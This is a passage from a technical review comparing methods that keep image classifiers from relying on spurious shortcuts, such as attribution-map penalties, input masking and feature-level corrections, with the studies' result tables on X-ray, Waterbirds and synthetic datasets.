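Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, supplied the relevant region and then measured whether the networks with better maps also generalised better. They used three tasks:

- In synthetic images, the network had to tell one cross from two. A box in a bottom corner gave away the answer in training and pointed to the wrong answer in testing.
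- In chest X-rays from two hospitals, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital, and in testing 90% came from the other.
- In a second set of X-rays, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. It was reversed in the same way.

The pneumonia images came with boxes around the signs of disease. For the heart task, the researchers used a circle that cut off the edges of the image, where differences between the hospitals were visible.

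They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways. The simplest alternative to standard training shuffled all the pixels outside the marked region and trained only on the result. A method called ActDiff showed the network both the whole image $x$ and the shuffled version $x_m$, and penalised any difference between the network's internal features $o$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_m) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

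The penalty applies whenever the surroundings change the features, so it also discourages the network from keeping its old response to the shortcut. An adversarial method had the same aim but used a second network trained to distinguish the two sets of features.

The other two methods left the image alone and penalised the attribution map. With $u$ equal to 1 outside the marked region and 0 inside it, they minimise a loss of roughly the form

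$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert u * \nabla_x h(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR, 2017) defines $h$ as the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. GradMask uses the difference between the two class scores and does not square the norm. With two classes and a probability $p$ for one of them, the slope of RRR's $h$ is $(1-2p)$ times the slope of the score difference. The RRR penalty is therefore zero at $p = 0.5$ however strongly the network responds to the shortcut, so a network can reduce the penalty by moving its predictions towards 0.5.

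The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the reversed test sets, averaged over ten runs. Guessing scores 0.50, and a network that follows the reversed shortcut scores lower. "Overlap" is the area shared by the gradient map's highest-scoring pixels and the marked region, divided by the total area the two cover.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
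|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Surroundings shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The best map and the best score never came from the same method. On pneumonia, GradMask had the highest overlap but did no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the highest AUC but a slightly worse map than standard training. On the heart task, shuffling the surroundings gave the highest AUC but lowered the overlap. Better maps and better generalisation went together across all the runs only on the synthetic images.

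Viviano and colleagues suggest two reasons why a better attribution map may not mean better generalisation. A filter that the network learns inside the marked region can also respond to similar patterns outside it, so the map may spread beyond the region even if the network has learned the right features. The shortcut may also lie inside the region, where none of these methods removes it. The direction of an X-ray beam, for example, affects the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders.

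The circle in the heart task covers much more than the heart, so high overlap with it does not mean the map falls on the heart. On pneumonia no method exceeded 0.17, so the comparison is among poor maps and gives little evidence of what a good map would achieve.

The methods could also lower performance when there was no shortcut to remove. With the beam direction balanced across the classes, standard training scored 0.76 on pneumonia, ActDiff 0.60 and shuffling 0.50. Only images with pneumonia have boxes, so if the healthy images were shuffled completely, an intact rectangle would have predicted pneumonia during training. That might explain why the network trained with shuffling did no better than chance on whole images.

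### Changing the image or penalising the map

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, made the same comparison with shortcuts they controlled fully. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures in ten classes, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, and the network had to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, but in only 10% of the shifted test set, which is chance for ten classes.

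They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already trained on ImageNet. Because they had built the images, they knew the exact outline of each item, and they used it in four additions to the ordinary loss:

| Addition | What it trains the network to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the item when a plain background replaces everything else |
| Uncertainty | Give all classes equal probability when a circle covers the item |
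| Invariance | Keep the attribution map from scoring anything outside the item |
| Alignment | Make the attribution map match the item's outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the image. Invariance and alignment penalise the map.

Changing the image raised accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 points on average, while penalising the attribution map raised it by at most 1.6. The penalties affected the maps much more, raising the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency gave the clearest gains in accuracy, mainly for the square and for backgrounds that matched the item very often, while uncertainty rarely helped.

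These figures are somewhat inflated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each addition by its accuracy on the shifted test set. The smallest gains are the most likely to result from that choice. However, choosing weights the same way produced no noteworthy gain on images without any shortcut, so it probably does not account for most of the 4.8 points.

They also tested the ResNet-18 on images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. After training with sufficiency, it usually did better on the item alone and relied less on the square or the background. The map penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. Reliance on the shortcut fell even though sufficiency keeps the unaltered images in training, where the shortcut still predicts the label. That is mildly encouraging for RelDrop, which also mixes masked and whole images, but sufficiency removes the square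 from every masked copy, while RelDrop might leave it in.

How much the maps improved also depended partly on the attribution method. The penalties acted on gradients, and the gains were clearest in maps that use gradients. The gains were weaker in maps from occlusion and LIME, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the network had stopped using the surroundings, those maps should have improved clearly too.

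The form of the invariance penalty may explain some of this. Dembinsky and colleagues rescale the map $\xi$ so that its scores add up to 1, and then penalise the part outside the item's outline $E$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \xi * (1-E)\rVert_1$$

The penalty therefore depends on the share of attribution outside the item, not the amount. Suppose the gradients add up to 2 inside the item and 2 outside, so half of the attribution is outside. If the network raises the inside total to 8, the outside share falls to 20%, even though the network responds to the shortcut as strongly as before.

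More plausible maps were not reliably more faithful, either. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering the regions that a map ranked highest and lowest and comparing the effects on the output. When backgrounds matched the item 95% of the time, sufficiency made the ResNet-18 more accurate and less reliant on the background, but its maps became less faithful under all six attribution methods tested. Before any correction, maps could be highly faithful because they marked the corner square. These are the maps a masking defence can use, although they look wrong to a person.

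### Why colour casts resist masking

Sufficiency helped much less with colour casts. A cast covers the object as well as its surroundings, like the scanner tint that MaskTune may miss, so the shortcut is still present in the clothing after the mask hides everything else. The clothing is grey, which makes the tint particularly easy to detect.

A more accurate attribution map would not help when the shortcut is a colour cast, because the map would cover the whole image and masking the areas it highlights would leave nothing to classify. Turning the images grey or changing their colours at random would remove the cast, but someone would first have to suspect that the network was relying on colour.

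The results for the square and the backgrounds support corruption, since changing the image altered the network's behaviour more than penalising its attribution map did. They do not show that an algorithm can find the right region unaided, because Sufficiency used the item's true outline and hid everything else. MaskTune and RelDrop have to choose the region using only the network's own attribution.

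### A stricter penalty on the map

Penalties on the map can work better than they did in those experiments. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that RRR fails because it checks the gradient only at the training image. Suppose a shortcut feature $s$ has the value 0.5 in a training image, and the network's score depends on it through $10\max(0, s-0.6)$. The slope at 0.5 is zero, so RRR imposes no penalty. If the feature rises to 1.0 at test time, the score increases by 4.

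Their method, R4, penalises the steepest slope it can find when the marked irrelevant features change by up to $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \big\lVert u * \nabla_x f(x + u * \xi)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $u$ is again 1 on the irrelevant features, and $\xi$ is now the change to the input. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, the search in the example would find the slope of 10. If the slope stays below some $\delta$ throughout the allowed region, moving the irrelevant features by a distance $d$ within that region can change the output by at most $\delta d$. A small penalty at the true maximum therefore limits how much the irrelevant features can affect the output, which a small gradient at one point does not.

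Computing the exact maximum is not feasible for large networks, so there are three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes, Adv-R4 searches for the worst change as an adversarial attack would, and Cert-R4 computes an upper limit by tracking the range of values each unit can take. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The "decoy" datasets contain planted shortcuts, and ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions. The fourth column shows results for RRR combined with an earlier method that limits how far the output can move.

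| Dataset | Standard | RRR | RRR with output limit | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (digits) | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM (skin) | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Decoy IMDB (text) | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

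Plain RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 63 points on Decoy MNIST, which would be hard to explain if map penalties changed only how the maps look. One difference is that RRR penalises the size of the gradient, so a network cannot lower the penalty by raising the gradient elsewhere. Cert-R4 did best on three of the four datasets where it was tested. Some of the differences between methods are uncertain, because Rand-R4 varied by 29 points between runs on the plant images and Cert-R4 by 9 on ISIC.

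R4 still needs someone to mark the irrelevant features, though Ghitu and colleagues report that marking 20% of the training examples can be enough. The results are evidence that a penalty on attribution can change behaviour if it covers more than a single point. They don't show whether the irrelevant features would have been identifiable from an attribution map without that marking.

### Masks that the network learns for itself

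Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, add small modules to a convolutional network. These modules use the network's internal features to select which locations to keep, and the network classifies from those locations only. The modules are trained with class labels and need no marked regions. An optional penalty gradually reduces the share of locations they keep from 100% to 25% or 35%.

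AIM thus keeps the region most useful to the network, while MaskTune hides it. The next table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny, a recent convolutional network. Waterbirds accuracy is for the worst group, and "on bird" is the percentage of the Grad-CAM map's total score that falls on the bird. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in every training image. In TravelingBirds, the background predicts the species only during training.

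| Network | Waterbirds 95%, accuracy | On bird | Waterbirds 100%, accuracy | On bird | TravelingBirds, accuracy | On bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6% | 68.3% | 39.6% | 57.2% | 59.5% | 74.4% |
| AIM, coarse layers, 25% kept | 92.7% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| AIM, finer layers too, 35% kept | 90.7% | 63.0% | 77.1% | 57.2% | 71.5% | 72.6% |

The large gains in accuracy do not depend on better maps. The version in the last row raised accuracy by 9 to 38 points, while the share of attribution on the bird fell on two datasets and stayed the same on the third. This agrees with what Viviano and colleagues found in X-rays.

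It is not obvious why the modules should choose the bird, since the background alone is enough to classify every training image correctly in the 100% version. One possible reason is that a bird fits into a quarter of the image better than a landscape does. Another is that the network had already learned to recognise birds from ImageNet. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that the bird had the higher attribution on Waterbirds anyway, whereas on Dominoes the shortcut did. Keeping the most useful region could therefore fail on Dominoes, and Alshami and colleagues did not test a dataset of that kind. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the masks, because the standard network used for comparison lacks AIM's additional layers.

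### Correction methods compared on very little data

Besides testing SpRAy, Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct a ResNet-18 that already relied on a shortcut. Two act on features inside the network and one edits the images, so the comparison is relevant to what to do once someone has identified a shortcut, although none of the five masks the input.

Most versions of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the class 98% of the time, which left only eight training images and two validation images in each group where it didn't match.

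Two of the methods, retraining the last layer on group-balanced data and Group DRO, are familiar from earlier. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both compare images of the same class with and without the shortcut to estimate the direction that corresponds to it in the network's internal features. P-ClArC then removes that direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it, much as RRR does for pixels.

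Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to edit each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If a face is still not smiling but the network now predicts a smile because the watermark is bolder, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with the label "not smiling". The teacher's check serves the same purpose as the one in PEEL.

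The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups. Every method used correct group labels except CFKD, which needs none. All rows except the last two are symmetric versions.

| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
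| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tissue samples, colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions that Delzer and Bender tested. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and such help would be expensive in practice. The other methods also had outside help, from correct group labels.

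The tissue samples came from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on these images by 26 points and CFKD by 23, so a shortcut that covers every pixel can be corrected. Neither method has to separate the shortcut from the core feature by location. But both failed on the asymmetric version, where only one group was rare.

Replacing the correct group labels with labels from SpRAy lowered most scores. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. But on the symmetric Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Such a small change in the labels cannot explain a seven-point difference. Delzer and Bender attribute it to the validation set, which has only two images per rare group, too few to choose settings reliably. Differences of that size between methods in the table may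 be just as unreliable.
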